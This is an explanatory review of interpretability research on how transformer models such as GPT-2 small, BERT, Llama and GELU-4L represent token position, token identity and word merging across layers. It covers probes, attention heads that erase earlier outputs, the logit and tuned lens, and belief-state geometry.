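Head 11 in layer 4 works differently. Its score is especially high for the previous token, apparently because several earlier heads of the first kind have already marked it. Averaging the computed positions in groups of ten badly damages head 2's pattern when done just before layer 2, but has little effect on head 11's when done just before layer 4.

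Changing what head 11 attends to can also change the model's prediction. In one prompt, GPT-2 small had to repeat " ninja turtle pirate" and gave " turtle" 99% probability after " ninja". An intervention redirected the head's attention as if " pirate" followed " ninja", and doubled the head's output. The model then gave " pirate" 65% and " turtle" 26%. Redirecting the attention without doubling the output changed little, perhaps because later layers also use the earlier previous-token heads.

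### Which word a token belongs to

Words have different numbers of tokens, so a model can't attend to the previous word just by looking back a fixed distance. In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, a post about a few hours of experiments, Nanda tested whether GPT-2 small represents which word a token belongs to. Each prompt opened with the same text of about 19 tokens, followed by seven random English words of one to three tokens each. Nanda recorded the residual stream after layer 3 at the last token of each word and trained a logistic regression on 10,000 examples to predict the word's position among the seven. The test prompts used words from a separate part of the dictionary.

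The probe clearly worked for the early words and did much less well for the later ones. Nanda didn't record its accuracy, so we can't compare it directly with a baseline, but we can calculate the baseline from the design. Since each word is equally likely to have one, two or three tokens, the best guess from absolute position alone would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 14% for chance. The probe can also detect whether the token begins with a space. In this set-up, only one-token words end in such a token, and at a given position, a one-token last word makes a higher word number more likely. With both clues, the best guess would be right about 61% of the time.

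Because the data were not balanced for position, Nanda also compared predictions at the same absolute position. The predictions still leaned strongly toward the correct word. Absolute position can't explain this, though the leading space might explain some of it. The experiment also didn't test whether GPT-2 small uses the directions that the probe found.

*Tiny Mech Interp Projects* suggests how the model might count words. An attention head could give a score of 3 to the line break before the sentence and 1 to every token that begins with a space, ignore everything else, and copy only the information that a token begins with a space. After the softmax, the share of attention on those tokens would be 0.12 for one word, 0.21 for two, 0.45 for six and 0.49 for seven. Each additional word raises the share by less, just as the gaps between successive values of 1/i shrink, which would explain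 why the probe had more trouble with later words. The post includes no test of whether such a head exists.

### Rotary and position-free models compared

Position-free models can recover position, but they still perform worse than models with explicit encoding. *NerVE* (2026) reports on models with GPT-2's architecture, trained from scratch on 26 billion tokens with a context of 512. Perplexity was 15.20 with rotary encoding and 16.78 without any positional encoding. In the position-free model, the representations in the middle and later layers also collapsed into fewer directions. The perplexity gap is much larger than the one Haviv and colleagues found, but they compared position-free models with learned positional embeddings, sinusoidal ones and ALiBi, not with rotary encoding.

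Rotary models and models without positional encoding can also compute position in different places. In *Deconstructing Positional Information*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed an artificial task that requires combining position with content, and rotary models did better on it than models with other encodings. When they removed heads one at a time, they found that nearly all the rotary model's positional processing depended on a single head in the first layer. The position-free model had no such head, and neither did a rotary model on a different task, so this concentration in one head is not a general property of rotary encoding.

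Vision transformers, which process patches of an image instead of words, allow a more direct test. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) compares models that add positional embeddings with models that use rotary ones. When positional embeddings are added, the stream has separate features for row and column. Rotary models rebuild both features through attention, apparently using the image border as a reference. Removing only the row rotations in the early layers left a probe for the row near chance, but a probe could still read the column. The effect might be weaker in language models, because their causal mask is a second source of position.

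### Position in the text and order in a list

A probe can recover a token's place in a list without recovering its position in the text. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, gave models with 665 million parameters lists of 20 objects in labeled boxes. At each box label, they trained one linear probe to predict the entry's place in the list and another to predict the object in the box. The probes read layer 15, well past the early layers, and these are the results for models trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens:

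| Model | Place in the list (%) | Object in the box (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention, rotary in every layer | 94.8 | 99.0 |
| Half the layers with a 128-token window, rotary in every layer | 91.6 | 98.8 |
| Half the layers with a 128-token window, rotary only in those | 82.7 | 99.4 |

Removing rotary encoding from the full-attention layers made list order harder to read but did not affect how well the object could be read. List order could still be read with 82.7% accuracy, far above the 5% expected by chance. Enouen and Galhotra didn't test a completely position-free model.

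List order and absolute position are easy to confuse here because, in a list of short, similar entries, the tenth always starts at about the same token. An earlier result that Dawes and colleagues report suggests that the stream can encode one without the other. In 2025, Puvvada and colleagues could predict absolute position from the stream of fully position-free models but not from models that combine sliding windows with position-free layers, as in the last row of the table. If this also holds for the models that Enouen and Galhotra tested, their probe must have used something other than absolute position. But the two studies used different models, and telling 20 entries apart takes less precision than finding a token's exact position. A stricter test would vary the length of the entries and of the text before them, then compare the probe's predictions at the same absolute position.

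## How deep into the network can the current token and its neighbours be read?

A linear probe can usually identify the current token well beyond the first layer, though less reliably as depth increases. Neighbouring tokens are usually harder to read. Accuracy depends on the model, the number of candidate tokens, the test text, and whether the token is the last piece of a longer word.

### Finding a token in its own sentence

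In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied BERT-Base, a 12-layer model with 110 million parameters in which every token can attend to the whole text. They ran 408 short inputs through it, averaging 58 tokens each. For each layer, they trained a linear map from the vector at a position back to the input vector at the same position. They then picked the token in the same text whose input vector was closest to the map's output by cosine similarity. At the last layer, this found the right token 93% of the time on held-out texts.

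Picking one of 58 tokens is much easier than picking one from a whole vocabulary. Suppose each wrong token has a 0.1% chance of being closer to the map's output than the right one. With 57 wrong tokens, the right one is closest about 94% of the time. With the 50,256 wrong tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, about 50 would be closer on average. In practice, the chance is higher for tokens whose embeddings are similar to the right one's, such as the plural of the same word. These rarely occur in the same sentence, which makes the lookup easier still.

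The lookup can also use position, because BERT's input vectors include a positional embedding. Brunner and colleagues cite earlier evidence that BERT discards much of its positional information after the third layer, so position is unlikely to explain the whole result. Position also makes part of the task harder, because two copies of "the" in the same text count as different answers.

The trained map matters more as depth increases. Without it, the lookup worked through the first four layers, where the vectors stayed close to their own input vectors, and then failed more and more often. A map trained on the first layer found fewer than 70% of tokens in the last two layers, while one trained on the last layer did better on most earlier layers than on its own. Some directions apparently carry the token through every layer of BERT, but a probe trained on an early layer may rely on other directions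 that later layers change.

The token remained readable even though it had become a small part of the vector. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how strongly each input token affects each vector. The token at the same position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token had the largest share in 30% of cases. As in the earlier example of distant context, a linear probe depends more on a usable direction than on a large share of the vector.

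Maps trained to recover tokens one, two or three places away succeeded much less often than those for the current token, and their accuracy fell with both distance and depth.

### The same lookup over the whole vocabulary

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, used a similar lookup but let every vocabulary item compete. Their probe first maps the vector h linearly to a vector z with the same number of dimensions. The score of item v is the cosine similarity between z and the item's input embedding e_v:

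`z = W h + b`

`s(v) = (z · e_v) / (|z| |e_v|)`

Dividing by |z| changes all the scores by the same factor, so it does not affect which item wins. If ê_v is the embedding scaled to length 1, the winner is the item with the highest value of

`(Wᵀ ê_v) · h + ê_v · b`

This is a linear probe whose rows are all computed from one learned matrix W and the fixed embedding table. In GPT-2 small, W would have about 590,000 weights, compared with over 38 million for a probe that learns a separate row for each token. Because all tokens share W, the probe can recognize tokens absent from its training data. But if a layer arranges the tokens in a way that no single W can match to the embedding table, this probe may fail where one with separately learned rows would succeed.

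Rizwan and colleagues report both accuracy and cross-entropy, but the accuracy is easier to interpret. Their formula applies a softmax to cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, without scaling them first. With a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, even a perfect match would therefore get a probability of at most 0.015%.

They tested models from the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families and two text-embedding models with 8 and 12 billion parameters. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers and lowest in roughly the middle half of the network, then partly recovered before falling again near the output. In the models with a causal mask, any recovered accuracy beyond what could be predicted from context means that the information was still present in the middle layers. This doesn't follow for the 12-billion-parameter embedding model, which uses full attention, because information about the token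 could have been stored at other positions and copied back later.

The wording of a text can still affect its vectors in the middle layers, even though token accuracy is poor there. Rizwan and colleagues compared each text with a paraphrase and with a distractor that shared many of its words but had a different meaning. The models were especially likely to place the distractor closer to the text than the paraphrase around the depths where the token was hardest to read.

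### Word forms in GPT-2 small

The closest measurement for GPT-2 small concerns words rather than tokens. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models for a word's lexeme (the dictionary word that "walk" and "walked" share) and its inflection (such as past tense or plural). When a word had several tokens, they used the vector at the last one. Their linear probe was a regression with one output per class, and it predicted the class with the highest output.

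These are the accuracies for three of the smallest models, each with 12 layers. Goldfish is a family of small models, each trained on a single language, in this case English.

| Model | Property | Start (%) | 25% depth (%) | 50% depth (%) | 75% depth (%) | End (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) | lexeme | 84.0 | 73.7 | 67.1 | 61.8 | 53.0 |
| | inflection | 93.9 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 95.6 | 90.9 |
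| Goldfish (124 million) | lexeme | 92.6 | 85.9 | 75.5 | 69.0 | 65.2 |
| | inflection | 93.4 | 95.6 | 97.2 | 96.4 | 94.9 |
| BERT-Base (110 million) | lexeme | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| | inflection | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |

Inflection stays readable at every layer, while the lexeme becomes steadily harder to read in deeper layers. Li and Subramani caution that the lexeme task has far more classes and that rare words cause most of the errors, so part of the accuracy gap could arise because that task is harder. But the classes are the same at every layer, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why lexeme accuracy falls with depth.

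They also ran a control task that gives every word form a random label. In GPT-2 small, lexeme accuracy was only 10 to 17 points above control accuracy, and they conclude that the high early scores mostly reflect surface correlations. But a lexeme probe mostly has to recognize the word form, so the control task is nearly the same as the real one. The control accuracy shows how well a probe can recognize individual word forms. Calculated as their accuracy minus their selectivity, it is 74% at the start of GPT-2 small and 41% at the end.

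A quarter of the way through GPT-2 small, selectivity for inflection had risen from 34.7 to 57.6 points, nearly all because the probe had become worse at memorizing words. Its accuracy on the control task, which measures that memorization, had fallen from 59.2% to 37.2%. Inflection itself had hardly become easier to read, with accuracy up by only 0.9 points.

Training seems to strengthen the decline in lexeme accuracy. Li and Subramani also probed saved copies of two larger models, Pythia 6.9B and OLMo 2 7B, from earlier in training. Lexeme accuracy was highest in the early copies and tended to fall with further training. We would not expect this if later layers obscured the word simply by adding more vectors to the sum.

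### A narrow model on simple text

Exact token identity can remain easy to read halfway through a narrow model. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a 24-layer model with 114 million parameters and a 512-dimensional stream, the same width as GELU-4L's. It uses latent attention, in which the heads build their values and most of each key from a shared 128-dimensional compression of the stream. The rest of each key comes directly from the stream and receives the rotary encoding.

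At layer 12, linear probes on the stream and on the compressed copy had these accuracies:

| Property | Classes | Stream (%) | Compressed copy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | 32,768 | 96.5 | 73.4 |
| Next token | 32,768 | 40.1 | 19.7 |
| Position, in 16 bins | 16 | 37.2 | 21.7 |

The current token was therefore still far easier to read than the model's likely prediction. But the test was easy. S and colleagues trained and tested the probes on 12,800 tokens from 100 passages of TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that was also used in the last part of the model's training. The vocabulary has 32,768 items, but only those in the 100 passages could be the right answer. The same probes might do considerably worse on ordinary web text.

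Each position bin covers eight tokens, and chance is 6.25%. The stream's 37.2% fits the previous section's picture of the model computing a coarse position for itself, although the words at the start of a simple story also partly reveal their position. The compressed copy's position accuracy is more than three times chance, although S and colleagues call it near chance and describe the copy as carrying only content. It seems more accurate to say that the copy carries less position information than the stream.

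### The last piece of a word or name

Average accuracy hides a difference between kinds of token. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) probed Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, which have 32 layers each. They trained separate probes to predict the current token, the next one, and each of the three before it. They did this for every layer, as well as for the embeddings and the final output, for a total of 170 probes per model. Each probe learned its own row of weights for every vocabulary item and took six to eight hours to train.

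Because these models add no positional embedding, the probes on the embeddings provide the baseline that uses only the current token.

On a broad sample of text, Feucht and colleagues found that the current and previous tokens became gradually harder to read with depth in Llama-2-7b, while the next token became easier to read. They then tested prompts about well-known subjects such as *Star Wars*. At " Wars", the last token of the name, probe accuracy for both " Wars" and " Star" fell within the early layers, much more sharply than at other tokens in the prompts. The drop was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of names. Single-token names showed no such drop, and probes could read the token before them nearly 100% of the time.

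The sharp drop occurred in both models. It also occurred for ordinary words with several tokens and for names in Wikipedia articles, so the short prompts did not cause it. Rare tokens probably do not explain it either. The training sample had only 428,000 tokens, or about 13 per vocabulary item for Llama-2-7b and three for Llama-3-8b, so the probes can hardly have learned the rarest items. But if the drop occurred because names contained tokens that the probes had not learned, the first and middle tokens should have shown the same drop. Token sequences from names were also about as frequent in the training sample as other sequences.

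Feucht and colleagues call this effect token erasure and suggest that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole word. Their probes show that the pieces become harder to read, but not that any later component deletes them by writing their negative.

The effect is also too irregular to identify individual words reliably. Feucht and colleagues scored each sequence of tokens by how much the probes' probabilities for its tokens fell between layers 1 and 9, with a penalty if the probabilities also fell for tokens outside the sequence. They divided 500 Wikipedia articles into high-scoring sequences and kept those that occurred more than once. For Llama-2-7b, this produced about 1,800 sequences, 45% of them words or names with several tokens, but the list contained fewer than 2% of all such words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the sequences were words or names,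 though others were longer expressions such as "gold medalists".

### How the pieces come together

The merging of word pieces into one representation is called detokenization. Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied it with causal interventions rather than probes alone in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They artificially split words that are normally a single token. Llama-2-7B has a token for "poor", for example, but it can also be given " po" and "or". If the model merges the pieces well, the vector at "or" should end up close to the one it would have produced for the whole word. At layer 30 of 32, the cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.91 for " po" + "or" but only 0.48 for " err" + "or".

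The merging affects what the model predicts next. When "advanced" was split as " ad" + "vanced", the model's predictions nearly matched those for the whole word. When it was split as " advance" + "d", the predictions included "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started "draft" or "diet".

To find where the pieces combine, Busigin and Pinter copied activations from a successful split into a failed one:

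1. They ran " err" + "or", but replaced one component's output at "or" with its output from the run on " po" + "or".
2. They let the rest of the model run normally and measured how far the vector at layer 30 had moved toward "poor". A score of 100% means that it matched the whole word as closely as in the successful run.
3. They repeated this with pairs that share the first piece instead of the last, such as " fo" + "lder" and " fo" + "od".

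| Component replaced in layer 1 | Pairs with the same last piece | Pairs with the same first piece |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 53% | 1% |
| MLP output | under 28% | 53% |

When only the first piece differs, replacing the attention output has a large effect because attention brings information about that piece to the last one. When the first piece is the same, the attention outputs are nearly identical, so replacing them changes almost nothing. In that case, the MLP produces the difference by combining what attention brought with the last piece. Attention and the MLP played the same roles in the earlier example of actors' names, but in the first layer instead of the second.

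Two controls support this interpretation. Replacing the attention output with one from an unrelated word closed only 8% of the gap. In pairs of whole words, such as "the cat" and "a cat", the intervention had about an eighth of the effect it had on split words.

Longer words take more layers to process. In Llama-2-7B, replacing the whole stream vector at the last piece closed at least 80% of the gap starting at layer 2 for two-piece words and at layer 6 for six-piece words. These depths fall within the range of layers where the probes of Feucht and colleagues became unable to identify the pieces.

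The timing makes a connection plausible but does not establish it. Busigin and Pinter studied only words that have their own token, and did not train probes for the individual pieces. Feucht and colleagues studied words that the tokenizer naturally splits, but did not intervene. One could combine the two methods by testing whether "or" becomes harder to read after " po", where the pieces merge, than after " err", where they don't.

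The twelve models that Busigin and Pinter compared varied widely in how quickly they merged two pieces. The six models with rotary encoding reached the 80% mark between layers 1 and 3, and the five with learned positional embeddings between layers 5 and 10. GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, had closed only 2.3% of the gap after layer 1 and reached 80% at layer 7.

GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) share a tokenizer and training data. GPT-J, which uses rotary encoding, reached 80% at layer 1, while GPT-Neo, which uses learned positional embeddings, did not reach it until layer 5. They also differ in size, but across the whole group, size did not separate the models that reached 80% early from those that reached it late. Busigin and Pinter suggest, but have not tested, that with learned positions, heads first have to identify which token is the previous one.

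That explanation doesn't fit GPT-2 small well, because some of its first-layer heads already attend more to nearby tokens from the same word. But the model may still need several more layers to turn what those heads copy into a representation of the word.

A probe can predict from an early layer whether the merging will succeed. Busigin and Pinter subtracted the average vector of failed splits from that of successful ones, and scored held-out words by how far they lay along the resulting direction. At layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, a successful split scored higher than a failed one 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% of the time for words within sentences. They left out the middle 60% of cases, which made the two groups easier to separate.

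### Why the numbers differ

The probing studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| Study | Model | Candidates | Form of probe | Result for the current token or word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brunner and colleagues | BERT-Base, 110 million parameters | tokens in the same text, about 58 | linear map, then nearest input vector | 93% at the last layer |
| Rizwan and colleagues | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, and embedding models with 8 and 12 billion | whole vocabulary | linear map, then nearest token embedding | high early, lowest mid-depth, partial recovery |
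| Li and Subramani | GPT-2 small, 124 million | lexemes in an English corpus | linear regression | 84.0% at the start, 53.0% at the end |
| S and colleagues | 24 layers, 114 million | 32,768 items, few of which occur in the test | linear classifier | 96.5% at layer 12 |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, 7 and 8 billion | 32,000 or 128,000 items | softmax probe with a free row per item | gradual fall in general, sharp early fall at word ends |

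The largest disagreement comes mainly from differences in what the probes have to choose between. BERT scored 93% on one measure, but when Li and Subramani tested BERT-Base, their lexeme probe was right only 50.7% of the time at the end of the network, slightly less often than on GPT-2 small. BERT's training therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason for its 93%, even though BERT learns to fill in missing words at their own positions while GPT-2 learns to predict the next token.

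Accuracy seems to recover after the middle of the network in some models but not others. With the same lexeme probe at the same five relative depths, accuracy in Gemma 2 2B fell from 94.4% to 69.4% halfway through, rose to 79.2%, and ended at 72.8%. Accuracy also fell and recovered in OLMo 2 7B, but it only fell in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). Size does not explain the difference, because Pythia 6.9B is larger than Gemma 2 2B and showed no recovery. These figures cover only five of the layers that Li and Subramani probed, so a short dip between them would not show.

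The other differences could come from the models or from how they were tested, and the evidence doesn't show which. The 96.5% at layer 12 could reflect something about latent attention, or just the simple stories. Running the same probe on GPT-2 small with the same stories could help settle this. The pronounced dip in Rizwan and colleagues' results and the gradual fall in Llama-2-7b come from different models and different probes. If the middle layers arrange tokens differently from the embedding table, the restricted probe would exaggerate the dip. Running both probes on the same layers would show by how much.

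The choice of tokens also matters. Li and Subramani measured words split into several tokens at the last token, where Feucht and colleagues found the sharpest loss of token information. A tokenizer that splits more words could therefore make accuracy fall faster in one model than in another, even if both models treated whole-word tokens the same way.

### Models with only a few layers

None of these studies probed a model with fewer than 12 layers, so they include no measurements of GELU-4L. In GPT-2 small, they probed for lexeme and inflection at every layer, but not for the exact token or its neighbours.

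Relative depth is a poor guide to what we would find in GELU-4L. A quarter of the way through the network, three layers have run in GPT-2 small but only one in GELU-4L. All the models with learned positional embeddings that Busigin and Pinter tested needed at least six layers to reach the 80% mark in merging two pieces of a word. GELU-4L also has learned positional embeddings but only four layers, so it must merge words faster or less completely. We therefore can't assume that the ends of words show the same sharp loss in GELU-4L as in Llama.

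The missing measurement would not take much compute. After every attention block and every MLP, one could train probes for the current token and the three before it, and report accuracy separately for whole-word tokens and for the first and last pieces of split words. The embedding sum would be the baseline for the earlier tokens. In GELU-4L, this comes to 36 probes, four at each of nine measuring points.

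## What do later layers do to information written early?

Probes for the current token usually lose accuracy with depth, but the drop doesn't show what happened to the information. Later layers may have removed the vector that carried it, or changed the rest of the residual stream so much that a linear probe can no longer decode it. The clearest case of removal is in GELU-4L, where Janiak and colleagues followed the output of one first-layer head through the rest of the network.

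### Six heads that remove another head's output

To measure how much of a component's output b remains in the stream vector a, they used the projection ratio:

`PR(a, b) = (a·b) / |b|²`

If the stream consists of b and other vectors perpendicular to it, the ratio is 1. If a later component adds −b, the ratio drops to 0. Adding −b/2 instead drops it to 0.5. The ratio can also go above 1 or below 0, because other components may write along the same direction.

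The experiment went as follows:

1. Janiak and colleagues ran 300 samples of the training data through the model and tracked the output of every head and MLP. Head 2 in layer 0 stood out. Its ratio was about 1 at `resid_mid_0` and stayed there through `resid_post_1`, but after the attention block in layer 2 it was close to 0.
2. They then projected the outputs of all later components onto the output of this head. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 had consistently negative ratios. For the sum of the six, the median was −0.907, so together they typically removed about 91% of the vector. The middle half of the cases ranged from 70% to 113%, where anything above 100% overshoots.
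3. The six heads might have written this negative vector whether or not the first head had written anything. To check, the researchers subtracted the first head's output from the input that the layer 2 heads use to compute their values, and left the stream itself unchanged. The ratio after the attention block was then 0.91, compared with 0.12 in a normal run.

The six heads therefore erase the output, in that they compute most of the negative vector from it. In the modified run, the ratio still fell after layer 2, so later components seem to help remove the output too.

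Elhage and colleagues speculated that some components clear directions in the stream to make room for new information. The experiment confirms that one head in one small model clears a direction, but it doesn't show that any later component reuses that direction.

### Credit for a prediction the head didn't make

Erasure can mislead anyone who judges an early component by its effect on the output. Direct logit attribution takes a component's output c and multiplies it by the unembedding, skipping all the layers in between. Its contribution to the logit difference between tokens u and v is

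`(w_u − w_v)·c / σ`

where w_u and w_v are the unembedding vectors and σ is the standard deviation of the final stream vector. Apart from constants, the contributions of all components add up exactly to the model's logit difference. But they are not independent. Suppose an early head contributes +2 and later heads erase most of its output, which contributes −1.8. The early head seems important, although the net effect is only 0.2. If we removed the early head, most of the −1.8 would disappear too.

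Janiak and colleagues found this pattern in the logit difference between the model's top two predictions, measured at every position of 30 texts. The first head's contributions correlated at −0.70 with those of the six erasing heads, which cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution on average. These figures include only the part of the erasing heads' output that depends on the first head. With their whole output, the correlation was only about −0.16, possibly because these heads also have other functions.

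The researchers also constructed prompts on which the method gives a wrong answer. They looked for tokens whose unembedding vectors point in a similar direction to the first head's output, such as " bottom", and wrote prompts for which the model predicts those tokens. One prompt about a cupboard ends "either on the top or on the". Attribution credits the head with favoring " bottom" over " top". But when the researchers replaced the head's input with input from 300 unrelated texts, its attribution hardly changed, so the head can't have been using information from the prompt to identify " bottom" as the right word. The same replacement greatly changed the attributions of the heads that had the highest attributions on these prompts.

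An early head can make a large contribution to the score of a linear probe at a late layer, and a later head can then cancel it.

### What erasure does to a probe

Janiak and colleagues measured projections and didn't train any probes. The two can come apart completely. Suppose a head writes the vector (10, t), where the 10 is the same for every text and t is either 1 or −1, depending on the text. A later head could remove either part:

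| Later head adds | What remains | Projection ratio | Can a linear probe read t? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (10, t) | 1 | yes |
| (−10, 0) | (0, t) | 0.01 | yes |
| (0, −t) | (10, 0) | 0.99 | no |

The second row keeps all of the information even though almost the whole vector is gone, while the third loses the information even though the vector looks unchanged.

GELU-4L may be closer to the second row than we would conclude from the 91% alone. The first head's attribution was nearly the same for all texts, so much of its output may be constant, and removing a constant doesn't make a probe less accurate. However, the attribution was measured only along the few directions that separate the chosen pairs of tokens. The head could still write information about specific tokens along other directions, and we don't know how much of that information the later heads erased.

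The head's output may vary mainly with position. The head behaves much like a positional head, and the amount of erasure seemed to depend more on position than on text. Even complete erasure might therefore have little effect on a position probe, because GELU-4L's positional embedding is also in the stream. Components that ran before the erasure could also have used the head's output and written their own results to the stream.

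We could settle this by training probes for position and for earlier tokens at `resid_post_1` and `resid_mid_2`, in both the normal and the modified run. If accuracy fell only in the normal run, the erasure would have removed information the probe used.

### Early vectors in a growing stream

An early vector can also lose influence as the stream vector grows, even if no later component removes it. In GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2, the stream vector's length grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. In GPT-2 small, growth accelerates from layer to layer, while in some models from the research group EleutherAI, the vector gets shorter at some layers.

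The raw residual stream still contains the early vector at full length, but after the stream's norm has grown fivefold, the vector is only a fifth of its former size in the normalized copy that each block receives.

To delete a vector, a block has to write its negative at the right length, which is hard because LayerNorm removes the length of the stream from the block's input. Writing new information at a larger scale avoids this problem, so it may be easier for a model than deletion. The heads in GELU-4L can still delete information, perhaps because the length is predictable enough. They sometimes remove too little or too much, which may be partly because the length is hard to match.

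Growth in the residual stream's length shouldn't by itself hurt a newly trained linear probe much. GPT-2 XL's stream has 1,600 dimensions. If its length grew from 1 to 5 through added vectors in random directions, their total component along any one direction would typically be about 0.12, so an early signal of length 0.5 would still stand out clearly. For accuracy to fall much, later outputs have to vary along the directions the probe needs. Growth matters more if the researcher reuses one probe at several layers, or trains on normalized vectors with a penalty on large weights.

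Later layers depend on fairly distant earlier ones. When each block in GPT-2 XL received only the outputs of the N blocks just before it, the loss rose smoothly from 3.14 to nearly 9 as N shrank. This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of distance, because a tighter limit also affects more of the network.

### When the directions change

A probe also fails if a later layer moves the information to another direction. Suppose an early layer represents a property s as (s, 0), and a later layer adds (−s, s), so the stream becomes (0, s). A probe trained on the early layer now reads 0, although a new probe could read s perfectly. The projection ratio would also be 0, so a researcher could mistake the move for a loss of information.

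The logit lens is vulnerable to this problem because it is a probe that isn't trained for the layer it is used on. It applies the model's final LayerNorm and unembedding to the residual stream after an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing. The result is meant to be an early version of the model's prediction.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) showed in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this works reasonably well for GPT-2 but not for several other models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21 on their example text. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and the 125-million-parameter OPT, the top prediction was often the current token, so the lens was picking up token identity rather than a guess about the next token.

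Their correction is the tuned lens, which first applies a trained linear map to the stream vector h:

`tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A h + b)`

The vector b represents what the remaining layers add on average, and the matrix A converts the directions used at this layer into those used at the last layer. Belrose and colleagues trained A and b separately for each layer to match the model's final output, not the actual next token. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens in all the models they tested.

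A can improve a prediction just by removing material that would interfere with the unembedding, so a better prediction doesn't prove that information moved from one direction to another. Belrose and colleagues found more direct evidence in Pythia 12B. After they removed two unusually large dimensions, the directions in which the stream vectors vary were steadily less similar the farther apart the layers were.

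The change is mostly gradual, however. In the same model, a tuned lens trained for one layer usually worked at nearby layers with only a modest increase in loss. Loss increased more between layers whose vectors varied in less similar directions (the rank correlation between similarity and the increase was −0.78). Transfer was also worse from layers with the two large dimensions to layers without them than in the opposite direction. A probe that fails completely one layer later is therefore unusual enough to need an explanation, but failure across the whole depth of a network is less surprising. Brunner and colleagues moved a token probe for BERT from the first layer to the last, and it still identified many tokens, though fewer than a probe trained on the last layer.

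Belrose and colleagues also tried training a new unembedding for each layer, but this needed considerably more data and often ended with a worse perplexity than the tuned lens. Probes with a separate row of weights for every vocabulary item have the same training problem, so their poor accuracy may be due to too little training.

### What the next token doesn't require

The last layer has to predict the next token, and information that doesn't affect this prediction is useless there. To test whether models discard it, we need data for which we can calculate everything the earlier tokens reveal about later ones.

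Hidden Markov models provide such data. They are simple generators that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. One example endlessly repeats the pattern "0, 1, random bit". An observer who joins partway through knows the tokens but not the place in the pattern. The observer's belief state is the list of probabilities for each hidden state. If η is this list and T(x) holds the probabilities of emitting token x while moving from each state to each other one, the belief after seeing x is

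`η' = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x))`

Two belief states can give the same prediction for the next token and still differ about what follows:

| First two tokens seen | What comes next in the pattern | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the one after it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | the random bit, for certain | 50% | 0% |
| 1, 0 | the 0 or the 1, equally likely | 50% | 75% |

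In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from generators of this kind and used linear regression to predict the belief state from the residual stream. For the Mess3 generator, where different beliefs always give different predictions, the regression worked well at individual layers, including the last.

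The second generator, RRXOR, emits two random bits and then their XOR. It has 36 possible belief states, and many of them give the same prediction for the next token. Regression failed to recover the belief states from any single layer, including the last. It succeeded only when Shai and colleagues joined the vectors from all layers into one. The distances between the recovered beliefs matched those between the true beliefs (R² of 0.95) much better than those between next-token predictions (R² of 0.31).

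Joining layers helps because a probe can subtract one layer's vector from the next to recover what each layer added. Suppose one layer writes a in some direction, and the next adds b − a in the same direction. The vector after the first layer then contains a, the vector after the second contains b, and neither contains both. The RRXOR results would fit this reuse of directions, but Shai and colleagues didn't test for it. A probe on all layers also has several times as many inputs, so it needs its own controls.

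Even in a one-layer model, the representation of the belief state can differ before and after the MLP. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines such a model trained on Mess3. After attention, the stream vectors formed an intricate fractal, but they matched the pattern of the belief states only after the MLP. The attention head can only add up a separate contribution from each earlier token, and in this model the weight of a contribution shrank by a constant factor with every step back. A correct belief update can't treat the tokens separately, because the effect of each one depends on those before it. The MLP apparently corrects for this. The paper compares the main directions of variation, not probe scores, so it doesn't show how well a linear probe would do before the MLP.

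Larger models don't seem to discard belief states before the output. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 generators, which the models had to learn in context. Linear probes for the belief states reached peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. R² rose in the early to middle layers and stayed high afterward, even though most of the generators have belief states that contain more than the next-token prediction. The loss in the small RRXOR model is therefore not a general rule.

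Balcells and colleagues also trained a tuned lens on the true probabilities, and in most cases it made better predictions from an intermediate layer than the model's own output did. Some of the useful information in the residual stream evidently never reached the output.

### An estimate that falls as accuracy rises

Another way to follow the turn toward prediction is to estimate how much information each layer holds about the correct next token. Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, report that this quantity peaks before the last layers and then declines. One of their tests used GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to continue sequences that increase by a fixed step and wrap around after 13 values, with random numbers mixed in. They also tested it on sequences that wrap around after other numbers of values. These are their results, with layers counted from 0 and accuracy measured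 by taking a prediction directly from each layer:

| Layer | Estimated information | Accuracy, 13 values (%) | Accuracy, other numbers of values (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0185 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.2301 | 1.5 | 40.3 |
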